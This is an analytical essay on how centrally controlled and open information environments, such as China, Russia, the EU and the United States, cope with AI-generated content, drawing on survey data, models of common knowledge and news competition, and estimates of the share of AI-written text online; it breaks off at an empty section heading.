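# How centrally controlled and open information environments cope with AI-generated content

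## What is being compared, and what resilience means

An information environment is the set of media, platforms, laws, institutions and habits through which a country's people learn about public matters. Governments shape theirs to very different degrees. In China the state licenses news sites, requires a verified identity behind user accounts and orders platforms to delete posts. In the United States nobody needs permission to publish, and private companies make most decisions about what to take down. Most other countries fall between the two.

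Generative AI puts pressure on all of them at once. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the price of a passable article, a cloned voice or a few hundred plausible user accounts has fallen to almost nothing. Such material is called synthetic content, which covers text, images, audio, video or account activity that AI produced wholly or mainly, whether true, false or just poor. People disagree about which kind of country will cope best with it. Some expect central control to work best, because a state that can delete content at will can presumably also delete it in large volumes. Others favor openness, because anyone may publish a correction and no official can suppress it. A third group wants binding legal duties on platforms, with courts to keep the state in check.

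### From controlled to open

In a controlled environment the state can decide what circulates, through licences, platform liability, identity rules and removal orders. In an open environment publishing needs no permission, and the state may remove only narrow classes of unlawful content. In a rule-bound environment, which lies between the two, platforms are legally required to assess and reduce harm, while courts and published rules limit what the state can order them to remove. These categories lie on a scale without sharp borders, and a country can fall into one on licensing and the next on removal. Three tests largely determine where a country falls.

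| | Who may publish | Who is liable | Who can order removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Account holders with a verified identity; news services need a licence | Platforms, for what users post, and the users themselves | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies, without a court |
| Russia | Anyone, but bloggers with over 10,000 followers must register | Authors, under criminal law; platforms that fail to delete | The regulator Roskomnadzor, without a court |
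| Singapore | Anyone; larger news sites need a licence | Authors of deliberate falsehoods; platforms that defy an order | A government minister, with appeal to a court afterwards |
| Malaysia | Anyone; the largest platforms need a licence | Authors and licensed platforms | The communications regulator, with the licence as leverage |
| European Union | Anyone | Authors; platforms once they know of illegal content | National courts and authorities, with reasons and a right of appeal |
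| Taiwan | Anyone | Mainly authors | Courts, and agencies under particular laws |
| United States | Anyone | Mainly authors; federal law shields platforms from most suits over user posts | Courts, in narrow cases; victims of intimate-image abuse can demand removal |

China and Russia belong at the controlled end. China relies on platforms to police their users under threat of punishment, and on real-name registration, which the authorities have required since at least 2012. Russia relies more on blocking and on control of the network itself. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by the American nonprofit Freedom House, describes how fast these Russian controls have grown. In September 2025 the Russian authorities drew up a register of approved services that internet providers should keep running during shutdowns. In February 2026 a new law let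 the Federal Security Service shut down connections once the president issues a decree.

Singapore is harder to place. Anyone can post, and the courts hear appeals. But under the country's 2019 law on online falsehoods, a minister decides that a statement is false and orders a correction or removal, and the author can contest the decision only afterwards. This puts Singapore nearer to China than the European Union is. In the EU, an authority needs a legal basis and must give reasons, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create without telling them which opinions to delete. Malaysia has moved towards Singapore's position through licensing, which gives platforms a strong reason to comply with the regulator's requests.

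"Open" describes what the state may do and implies little about how much content stays online. American platforms delete spam, pornography, fake accounts and a good deal of lawful speech under their own rules, and the First Amendment protects their right to do so. Open states also restrict some content themselves. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove intimate images posted without consent. Vesteinsson also describes a Tennessee man whom police jailed for 37 days over a Facebook meme. Taiwanese agencies block websites through a mechanism that Freedom House considered opaque, and Focus Taiwan reported in 2024 that they had been sending Google and Meta a growing number of removal requests.

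Freedom House's scores give a rough outside check on these placements. They run from 0 to 100 and are based on 21 indicators of obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. In 2025 China scored 9, level with Myanmar at the bottom, and Taiwan scored 79, the best in Asia (Taipei Times, 2025). The United States scored 73 in 2026. The order matches the table, except that Taiwan comes out freer than the United States. The 2026 edition covers 38 countries, down from 72 a year earlier. The scores also measure freedom, and a very free country could still cope badly with AI fakes, so using them to decide which environment copes best would assume the answer.

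### Four things that share a name

Much of the argument over synthetic content goes wrong because people have different things in mind.

The familiar kind of AI-generated content is the deceptive fake, which is made to pass for real. Examples include a cloned voice of a candidate, a video of an explosion that never happened, and an invented document. A handful of such fakes can do damage.

With automated accounts, the concern is who is speaking or appears to be speaking. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels that news coverage tends to treat as one. At the lowest, human propagandists use AI to write faster. At the next, an operator centrally controls a network of invented personas. At the top are swarms of many AI agents that have lasting identities, divide up the work and adapt to how people respond. The paper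 reports no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and predicts that mixed teams of people and machines will come first.

Another kind of AI-generated content is junk, most of which is made to get clicks and has no political aim. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access (2024)* lists examples that are still typical: knock-offs of existing books and fake travel guides on Amazon, machine-made children's videos on YouTube, and ad-funded news sites written almost entirely by AI. The harm comes from the volume of junk, because readers have to dig through it.

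The last kind is harmless or useful. Examples in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) include help for people writing in a second language, summaries of difficult documents, and translation into languages that publishers neglect. A clinic's vaccination leaflet counts as synthetic content if a chatbot translated it into Tagalog.

These categories overlap. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes Emilio Ferrara's four-layer scheme of synthetic content, synthetic identities, synthetic interaction and, at the top, synthetic institutions. Synthetic institutions are networks of fake outlets and organisations that create a false appearance of agreement. A fake news site of this kind is at once junk, a set of false personas and a means of spreading deceptive fakes.

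Still, the distinction matters in practice because each defence works against only some kinds of synthetic content. An identity check may stop a bot farm but not a real, registered citizen who posts a cloned voice. A court order or a fact-check can deal with one famous fake but not with ten thousand travel guides, and a censor looking for political danger has little reason to bother with the guides. Labels are limited too. Loth and colleagues note that data recording a file's origin show who signed it, but not whether it is true. A rule requiring labels on everything AI made would cover the clinic's leaflet but miss a lie that a person typed by hand. A country can therefore resist one kind of synthetic content and not another, so a claim that it "copes" needs to specify which kind.

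### What coping would look like

Resilience here means the ability to keep exposure to falsehood and belief in it low, to recover quickly when falsehood spreads, and to keep true information available throughout. These four goals can conflict. Exposure means how much of a kind of content people see, not how much of it exists.

Iran in 2026 shows how far the four quantities can diverge. From February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, the government kept most of the population off the internet for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded. No one measured the four quantities there, so the entries below are inferences from Vesteinsson's account of the shutdown.

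| Quantity | What one would measure | Iran during the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many people see a falsehood, and how often | Very good: most people saw almost nothing online, fakes included |
| Belief | How many people accept it as true | Unknown |
| Time to recovery | Days until belief falls back after a falsehood spreads | Probably poor: few channels could carry a correction |
| Survival of true information | Whether people can still find accurate accounts of events | Very bad: missiles were falling and most people could not look anything up |

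Judged by exposure alone, Iran would have ranked among the most resilient countries that spring. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking, which is a good reason to reject comparisons that report only exposure. Iran is an extreme case, but milder versions of the same trade-off are routine wherever the authority that removes false rumours can also remove true ones.

The reverse profile also exists. People in an open country may see many fakes, believe few of them and have a reliable account within hours. There is no agreed way to weigh the rows against each other, so two careful people can look at identical figures and disagree about which country did better. Someone who fears panic will emphasize exposure and recovery, while someone who fears the government will emphasize the last row.

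### How big the flood is

Researchers have mostly counted text on the public web, and their headline figures run from a tenth to a half.

The lowest estimate of AI-written web content comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which found significant signs of AI authorship on one page in ten. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 onwards, and it estimated about 24% for August 2026. Dolezal and colleagues found roughly 35% for newly published "websites", by which they mean single web pages that the Internet Archive saved for the first time, each judged on its longest paragraph. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest estimate, 49.9%, but Graphite is a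 marketing agency and counted only articles and listicles.

| | Denominator | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages of any age, crawled July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for error | about 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived by mid-2025, with a paragraph of 100 words or more | Pangram v3, a commercial tool | about 35% |
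| Graphite | English articles and listicles dated early 2026, at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 49.9% |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different sets of pages. Many web pages are too old to have been written by a chatbot, and including them lowers the AI share. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages dated after ChatGPT's release, their estimate rose from 10% to 35%, the same as Dolezal's, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Graphite's estimate of half is higher still because it counts only articles, leaving out pages such as those of shops and clubs. The difference in what is counted also explains how Graphite can report a plateau since early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues find the total rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6. If AI writes half of all new articles every year, the AI share of all the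 text accumulated online keeps rising.

The gap between Pew and Visokay is more awkward. Both teams sampled the same archive, Common Crawl, a month apart, and both ran the same detector. Language widens the gap, since Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% and pages without English at 17.0%. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 10% against 33%. Detector error accounts for some of it. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written ones (its false positives) and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones. Then the true share is

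*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

For Pew, *f* is 0.10, and *a*, judging by pages older than ChatGPT, is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues measured *s* at about 0.72 on fully AI-generated English text. These values put the share of AI pages at roughly 13%. For the share to be 33%, Pew's setting would have to detect only 28% of AI pages.

Visokay's cutoff wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests a looser setting that also picks up lightly edited text. However, Pew Research Center got similar totals when it ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's stronger commercial model. The evidence supports an estimate of between a tenth and a third of English pages, and about that much precision. Some uncertainty will always remain because AI-generated text has no sharp boundary. As Axios notes in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a person may outline,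 draft or polish with AI and write the rest. Counting pages with any AI content gives a much higher figure. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs put it at 74% of new pages in 2025, as listed in the references of *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-written websites.

These counts have serious gaps as a basis for comparing countries. They cover text, not images or video, and mostly miss content behind a login, including much of social media. Three of the four cover only English. The fourth, by Visokay and colleagues, groups all other languages together and uses a detector that caught just 36% of AI text in their non-English tests (they correct for this, but on limited evidence). None gives a figure for the Chinese-language internet, and AI-generated text is best measured in the open, English-speaking world.

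A large share of AI text also does not mean a large share of falsehood. Dolezal and colleagues had human fact-checkers verify claims from their sampled pages and found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of errors. With only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but it would probably have caught a large drop in accuracy. They did find that AI-written pages resemble one another more and sound more cheerful. This evidence suggests that most AI text online is junk or harmless material, and that deceptive fakes are a small part of it that would barely show up in a count of web pages.

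### Why removal counts do not help

Governments and platforms often answer questions about synthetic content with the number of items they have removed, which measures their effort rather than how much remains online. If a platform removes one million of the two million AI-made videos uploaded in March and two million of the ten million uploaded in April, removals double, but the number left up from each month's uploads rises from one million to eight million. The removal count can also rise because moderators apply a looser standard and delete more genuine material.

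Australia's ban on social media for under-16s illustrates the difference between counting removals and measuring what remains. After the ban took effect in December 2025, the regulator reported around 5 million deleted accounts by March. Yet in one early survey, which Vesteinsson cites, 85% of under-16s said they were still using social media. Chinese enforcement campaigns and platform transparency reports usually give only the number of removals. Estimating how much of the targeted content remains would take an independent sample of what is still up, with a stated error rate for whoever checks it.

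## The case for central control

The best argument for central control concerns what citizens need to know about one another, not how many posts a censor deletes. It comes from two scholars at American universities who set out to defend democracy, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) treat a country as an information system with weak points, as a security engineer treats a computer network. They wanted to explain why the same disinformation campaigns steady the government in Russia and unsettle the United States.

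### Why a flood may hurt democracies more

Farrell and Schneier distinguish two kinds of political knowledge. Common political knowledge is what people in a society broadly agree on, such as who the rulers are and what entitles them to rule. Contested political knowledge is what people disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. Every country has both, but democracies and autocracies need agreement on different things.

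Democracies make use of disagreement. Nobody knows who will win the next election, so rival parties have to persuade voters that their policies would work. The essay *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018) explains that this contest requires voters to share knowledge of how elections work, who the parties and groups are, what they stand for and how they clash. Millions of ordinary people hold this knowledge between them, and no single office can look after it.

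A stable autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, who will stay in charge and what the rulers want. It benefits when people are unsure about other political groups, because opposition parties are less likely to form if nobody can tell which ones might emerge or how much support they would have.

| | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will rule in a few years | Contested | Common knowledge |
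| Who the other political actors are, and how they might combine | Common knowledge | Contested |
| Whether elections are fair | Common knowledge | Agreement not needed |

Flooding means drowning out unwelcome information with large volumes of other content instead of deleting it. Flooding is effective at making people unsure, so it turns common knowledge into contested knowledge. This destroys common knowledge that a democracy needs, while in an autocracy it mostly adds to uncertainty that already benefits the rulers.

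Suppose a country has four real citizens' groups, including a farmers' union and a tenants' association. A month before an election, someone uses AI to invent 196 more, each with a website and members who post every day, so that only 2% of the groups are real. A tenant looking for the candidate renters support finds dozens of tenants' groups backing different candidates. Candidates cannot tell which endorsements will bring votes, so they cannot bargain sensibly over alliances. After the count, the losers can claim that the winner's movement was fake, and the winner will struggle to prove otherwise.

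Now put the same 196 fakes into a one-party state. Everyone still knows who governs, and there is no competitive vote to discredit. The people in difficulty are those who might have opposed the government. Someone thinking of joining a group gains *b* if it is real and loses *c* if it is fake, perhaps because the police run it. If a share *q* of the groups is real, joining is worth the risk only when

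*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

With *q* at 0.02, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. Most people would stay at home without the censor having to delete anything.

The result depends on what the fake groups post. If all 196 demanded that the ruler resign, and people took even some of them for real, discontent would look widespread, which the ruler wants to avoid. The asymmetry therefore holds best for floods that confuse people. A one-party government would still care a good deal about who was behind the flood.

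Farrell and Schneier wrote four years before ChatGPT, and AI has since made the floods of content they had in mind cheaper to produce. They recommended strengthening public confidence in democratic institutions, making political funding transparent, and treating domestic attacks on common knowledge as seriously as foreign ones. A supporter of central control can accept all their premises and still conclude that, if floods are now cheap and permanent, a system is safer when it does not depend on citizens knowing who is real.

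When Farrell posted the essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber as *Democracy as an information system* (2018), one commenter argued that free speech would wear away common knowledge even without floods or other attacks, because free people end up disagreeing about almost everything. That would strengthen the case for control. Others doubted that democracies ever had much common knowledge to lose. One pointed to Northern Ireland, where people have never agreed on who may rightfully rule, and another to American friends who had disputed basic facts with him all his life. If democracies can get by with so little agreement, a flood does less damage than the theory predicts. Farrell and Schneier do not say how much agreement is enough, so their argument implies that floods do harm but not how much.

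### The Chinese official case

China's leaders instead defend control on grounds of public order, the Communist Party's survival and each state's right to run its own internet. Xi Jinping, the president and Party general secretary, gave the fullest recent statement in *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地* (2026), an essay whose title calls for making the internet a key front for ideology, morals and culture. He delivered it as a speech to the Politburo on 28 November 2025, and the Party journal *Qiushi* printed it in its 1 December 2026 issue.

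In the English translation by Jia and Liu (2026), *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance*, Xi warns that a Party that cannot meet the challenge of the internet "cannot hope to govern over the long term". The state news agency Xinhua left that sentence out of its summary, *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), which it published the day after the speech.

One of the essay's six points, though, deals with harms that ordinary users would recognise. Xi lists disorderly livestreaming, the excesses of celebrity fan clubs, online abuse, the publishing of people's private details, and rumours. He presents action against them as a response to public complaints, and concedes that the disorder keeps coming back. He wants platforms to take the main responsibility for dealing with it, under Party leadership and government supervision, and officials to enforce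 this with licences, rewards and fines.

Xi also wants more wholesome content online, arguing that it makes it harder for harmful material to gain a foothold. He asks for clear standards of what counts as good and bad. Outsiders will find these standards the hardest part of the official case to accept, because a clear standard helps users only if it is right, and Xi provides no way for anyone outside the Party to show that it is wrong.

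Xi says little about synthetic content. He asks for clearer compliance rules on labelling AI-generated content, in a sentence about rumours, and lists deepfakes with addictive design and data leaks as abuses of technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Xinhua summary, concluded that he appears to see AI more as an aid to Party control than as a threat to it. The full text fits that reading, since he calls for stronger technical means to stop harmful information from spreading and to keep online agitation from moving offline.

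The claim about sovereignty is older. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2015, Xi argued that each country has the right to choose how it develops and regulates the internet, without interference from others. China Diplomacy (2025), a Chinese government website, has since promoted the country's approach as an alternative model for organising the digital world. In the Henan government's *Xi champions shared future in cyberspace* (2025), Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, presents Xi's vision as a guide to developing cyberspace worldwide, and unnamed experts add that AI has made that vision more relevant.

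The principle has some appeal outside China, since the EU and the United States also want to set their own rules. But it settles only which government may decide, not whether citizens agreed to the arrangement, and in a one-party state they have no election in which to reject it. Xi also applies the principle unevenly. In the same essay, he wants Chinese media and platforms to operate internationally and win "discourse power" in struggles over world opinion, which means reaching into other countries' information environments while closing off his own.

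### One rule for every platform

The practical argument for central control is easier to separate from Chinese politics. Much AI junk exists because somebody earns money from it, and no platform wants to be the first to stop paying. Suppose two video apps, A and B, both pay people to watch. The figures are invented profits, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps paying viewers | B stops |
|---|---|---|
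| A keeps paying viewers | 10, 10 | 14, 6 |
| A stops | 6, 14 | 12, 12 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by continuing to pay. If B pays, A earns 10 by paying and 6 by stopping. If B stops, A earns 14 by paying and 12 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both keep paying and earn 10 each, although each would earn 12 if both stopped. An authority with power over both firms can make them both stop. It can also impose a rule that costs both firms money, if it thinks the public gains more than they lose.

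*China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, alongside mass removals, China's broadcasting regulator called on platforms to end cash-for-watching schemes for microdramas (very short serial videos, now mostly AI-made). It also asked them to change their recommendation algorithms and remind viewers to take breaks. Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent, described this as an unprecedented intervention in how the industry wins and rewards its users. In his essay, Xi tells officials more generally to cut the chains of profit that feed online disorder.

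A censor who deletes posts one at a time will always be slower than a machine that writes them. Taking away the advertising money reduces the number made, without anyone having to judge each one. This seems to me the strongest practical argument for central control, at least against junk. It is much weaker against deceptive political fakes, whose makers often do not care about the money.

The argument has two gaps. The first is that a legislature can also bind every platform at once, so the table supports common rules but does not by itself support censorship. Central control does add speed, since a Chinese regulator can act without a court and a platform has little chance of resisting. The second gap is the risk of error. In *Internet Speech Will Never Go Back to Normal* (2020), the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Andrew Keane Woods pass on the writer Evelyn Douek's warning that when platforms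 pool their censorship decisions, accountability falls, and mistakes spread further and become harder to fix. A single regulator for every platform is the extreme case of such pooling. If one firm wrongly bans a true report, readers may still find it on another platform, but a wrong order to all of them removes that alternative.

### A stable government and an informed public

Farrell and Schneier explain why some governments survive a flood of content. That is a separate question from whether the people living under those governments know what is going on, and the best cross-country evidence is only about survival.

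In *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, Sato and Wiebrecht (2024) compared 148 countries from 2000 to 2022. They used experts' ratings of how often each government spreads false information to its own population, and identified the years in which a sustained move towards or away from democracy began. Among autocracies, the predicted chance that democratization begins in a given year falls from 10% at the lowest level of government disinformation to 0% at the highest. Among democracies, the predicted chance that a move towards autocracy begins rises from 0% to 7% over the same range. The pattern holds when they leave out Russia, China and the United States.

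This fits Farrell and Schneier's argument but only partly supports it. Sato and Wiebrecht studied falsehoods from governments, whereas a flood may come from anyone, and their data stop in the year ChatGPT appeared. Their result for autocracies is also more robust than their result for democracies, which disappears in one alternative model that accounts for how long a country has gone without a change. Causation may also run the other way, since a leader who already plans to dismantle a democracy has good reason to lie more. Sato and Wiebrecht try to address such problems by using countries' communication technology in the year 1500 to predict internet use today. This helps to separate the effect of the internet from the effect of disinformation, but it cannot show whether the lying came before the plan.

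Even if the numbers are exactly right, a government that lies successfully counts as a success in them. Sato and Wiebrecht note that authoritarian governments regularly manipulate figures on economic growth and Covid-19 deaths, and they see this as one way rulers escape blame. A government that hides an epidemic and stays in office has proved stable, but its citizens have lost information they needed to protect themselves. Farrell and Schneier describe something similar in Russia, where nobody knows which parties and voices are genuine, and the result is paranoia and despair. So the uncertainty that protects the rulers directly harms the public. The theory does not address any of the four parts of resilience for citizens of an autocracy, and it implies that their rulers have a motive to damage at least one of them, the survival of true information.

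Autocracies have a motive for central control because they have to prevent discontent from becoming common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and also know that others know. Suppose 600 of a factory's 1,000 workers are angry enough to strike, but each will do so only if at least 300 others join. Because nobody dares to complain aloud, each angry worker guesses that only 100 colleagues feel the same, and nobody strikes. Then a post about unpaid wages collects 600 visible messages of support. No one has changed their mind about the employer, but the workers now strike because everyone can see the number and knows that the others can see it too.

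Farrell and Schneier's real-world example is Tunisia. Before the uprisings of 2011, the government required people to support it in public, so nobody could tell how many others hated it. But it paid too little attention to Facebook, where Tunisians told one another how they felt, and when one incident set off a protest they quickly organised mass demonstrations. The information that endangered the government was true, and outside evidence that a government is manipulating what people know is dangerous to it for the same reason.

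A censor who wants to prevent an uprising like Tunisia's must therefore suppress some accurate information, especially about how many people share a grievance. This helps explain why Xi wants to keep online agitation from moving offline. False content can also help prevent an uprising. Sato and Wiebrecht point out that propaganda works even on people who see through it, because they may assume that others believed it, or take its brazenness as a sign that the government is strong enough to punish them.

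### What the defenders answer

One argument for central control is that open countries have censors too. Goldsmith and Woods made this case in *The Atlantic* during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and caused some outrage by concluding that China had been "largely right" in the debate over freedom and control of the internet. They pointed out that American platforms already employed tens of thousands of people to review posts, under pressure from Washington and Brussels. Facebook's own figures showed that its reviewers had made mistakes in about 15% of appealed bullying cases and 10% of appealed hate-speech cases. Goldsmith and Woods also noted that China, Russia and other states had warned in 2009 of an "information war" against countries' political systems, seven years before Russia interfered in an American election.

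Much of this is persuasive as a description, but it supports the Chinese system less than the phrase "largely right" suggests. Goldsmith and Woods argued that a mature internet needs monitoring and speech control, and that governments must play a large part in both. Their later piece for Lawfare, an American site on law and security, stressed how badly the United States had underrated the downsides of open networks. One can agree with all of that and still want courts, published rules and a free press to check whoever holds those powers.

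Defenders also reply that citizens value stability. Most people would rather not live through a contested election that turns violent, and someone harassed by strangers online may care more about prompt help than about the theory of free speech. This is a fair point that comparisons counting only freedom miss. But citizens must then trust the government to use its power against harassers and rumour-mongers and not against someone who reports a real epidemic. The theory of common knowledge gives no reason to expect such restraint, and it predicts that rulers will act against people whose true reports threaten them.

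A last reply is that rulers can stay well informed even where the public cannot speak freely. Xi tells officials to get better at using the internet to learn what people think, and a government that reads complaints carefully might fix problems before they grow. It could then delete the complaints to keep them from becoming common knowledge. But people who expect deletion or punishment complain less, and local officials have reasons not to tell their superiors what they hear. The government, like its citizens, then risks losing accurate information.

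## The case for open information environments

Defenders of openness argue first that officials who delete what they believe to be false will sometimes delete something true, and are unlikely to find out if nobody may publish a reply.

### More speech as the remedy

The classic statement of this argument is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill, an English philosopher, thought that people hold many wrong opinions but can correct them through experience and discussion, provided others are free to present opposing facts. We can therefore trust a belief only to the extent that others have been free to challenge it. A government that bans criticism of a belief removes the best reason to trust it, even if the belief is true.

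Governments often say they restrict harmful content without judging what is true, as Xi does when he asks for clear standards of good and bad. Mill argued that people disagree about harm as much as about truth, so an official would have to be infallible to judge either. He gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened man of his age. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely feared that their religion would break society apart.

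Mill counted the idea that truth always wins among the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat, and noted that rulers had crushed the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. He thought truth's only advantage was that someone would eventually rediscover it.

In 1927 US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis turned the idea into a legal test, in an opinion excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*. The Court had upheld Anita Whitney's conviction under a California law after she attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis accepted the result but not the reasoning. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, he wrote, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". Under his test, the state may restrict speech only when serious harm is too close to allow discussion first, and citizens can ask a court whether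 there was an emergency. The Court adopted a similar rule in 1969.

Brandeis's case for open debate depends on there being time to expose falsehoods, and AI makes that condition harder to meet. Rice's *Digital resilience in the age of synthetic media* describes a fabricated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread in May 2023. Users debunked it, but the US stock market had already dipped, so the correction came too late for anyone who had sold shares.

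Mill's argument for open discussion applies to deciding whether a recording is fake, even though he and Brandeis were writing about opinions. Deleting a cloned voice suppresses no opinion that anyone holds, but an official with the power to delete fakes can also declare an embarrassing genuine recording fake. In a controlled environment, nobody is allowed to publish evidence that the recording is real.

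### Why rivals help

The modern case relies less on debate and more on competition. In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) point out that the number of outlets means little by itself. Ten newspapers that reprint one wire story add nothing to it, and a monopoly could in principle collect all the evidence and summarise it honestly. Competition matters because it changes outlets' incentives.

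One effect is to make silence expensive. Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, in which *N* outlets all hold the same damaging story. An outlet that prints it alone earns *R*. The government gains *V* if the story stays secret, but one publication is enough to reveal it, so the government must pay every outlet at least *R*. It can afford to do so only if

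*V* ≥ *N* × *R*

If secrecy is worth 50 and the scoop is worth 10, the government can buy off five outlets but not six.

In 1971 a court order stopped the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked them, offered them to three television networks, which all refused, and then to the *Washington Post*, which published them and greatly improved its reputation. In 2004 CBS delayed broadcasting photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib at the Defense Department's request, but went ahead when it learned that a rival was about to publish.

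The model assumes that the government pays outlets, but Gentzkow and Shapiro add in a footnote that if it instead threatens a severe enough punishment, it may deter any number of them without ever carrying out the threat. Having many outlets is therefore little protection where one regulator can revoke all their licences. The *Post* and the *Times* had rivals, and the Supreme Court also ruled in their favour.

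Competition also exposes errors, because people who can compare newspapers can notice facts that one of them left out. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, which mostly involved Republican congressmen, Republican papers at first called the story a lie. Democratic and independent papers kept reporting it, and the Republican papers eventually printed just as many of the key facts, probably because their readers would have found out anyway.

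### Ten outlets and one filter

A hypothetical example shows the value of independent outlets. A convincing forgery appears in two countries. One has a single national filter with a 5% chance of missing the forgery, in which case everyone sees it. The other has ten outlets with equal audiences, and each independently has a 30% chance of being fooled.

| | One filter | Ten independent outlets | Ten outlets that all copy one source 20% of the time |
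|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the audience fooled | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that at least six in ten are fooled | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Chance that everyone is fooled | 0.05 | 0.000006 | 0.06 |

The filter is much better on average, but when it fails, it fails completely, whereas the ten independent outlets almost never all fail together. On a typical day three of them publish the forgery and seven do not, so anyone who checks several outlets can find out that something is wrong. True reports are protected in the same way. If each outlet wrongly rejects a true story with probability 0.3, at least one of the ten will almost certainly publish it.

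Competition between news outlets does little to protect someone who reads only one of them. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. In the model, competing newspapers move towards the extremes on divisive subjects to please these readers. A person who read every paper could still form an unbiased view, but few people do.

The outlets also have to be independent. If there is a 0.2 probability that all ten copy one source, the chance that at least six fall for the forgery is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.047, or about 0.098. The chance that all ten are fooled rises to 0.06, which is higher than the chance that the filter fails. With these numbers, total failure becomes more likely in the open environment than with the filter once the probability of copying exceeds about one in six.

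### What makes outlets copy each other

Copying is old and very common. For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2019), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything French news media put online in 2013. A quarter of the stories reappeared elsewhere in under four minutes, which left little time to check them, and only 33% of the content was original.

AI adds errors to material that news outlets copy. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* both ran a summer reading list in which more than half the titles were invented books attributed to real authors (Fortune, 2025). Both papers had taken the list from the syndicate King Features, whose writer had used AI and not checked the result. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a "handful" of publications had used the same supplement. The case also shows how rival outlets can expose such errors. 404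 Media did so within days in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

Outlets can also share an owner. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that news traffic in the median of 42 well-covered countries was as concentrated as if about six equal owners shared it. The probability that six independent owners would all fall for the forgery is 0.0007, still far below the filter's 0.05, so concentration on this scale does much less damage than copying.

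Shared ranking systems may concentrate attention further. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 54% of people across 48 markets get news through social media and video networks, and 10% through AI chatbots. Carragher and Carley found that seven AI systems' citations of news sites were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as the sites' traffic. They also found that the systems favour a country's state-controlled outlets when asked in that country's language, so a controlled environment can influence answers given outside it. It is not yet clear whether readers will follow the citations.

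Then there are the models themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Copies of one model are worse still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters among ten such agents is

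10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

These tests used exam questions and forecasts, not forgeries. Newsrooms also do not rely on AI for everything. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI use in about 9% of recent articles, concentrated in a subset of smaller papers.

Outlets can sometimes benefit from sharing a tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, concludes that having everyone use one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. If all ten outlets used the same detector and it missed only 5% of forgeries, their average miss rate would fall from 30% to 5%. They would then fail together exactly as often as the national filter fails, but any editor could still overrule the detector.

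### Cheap to write, costly to check

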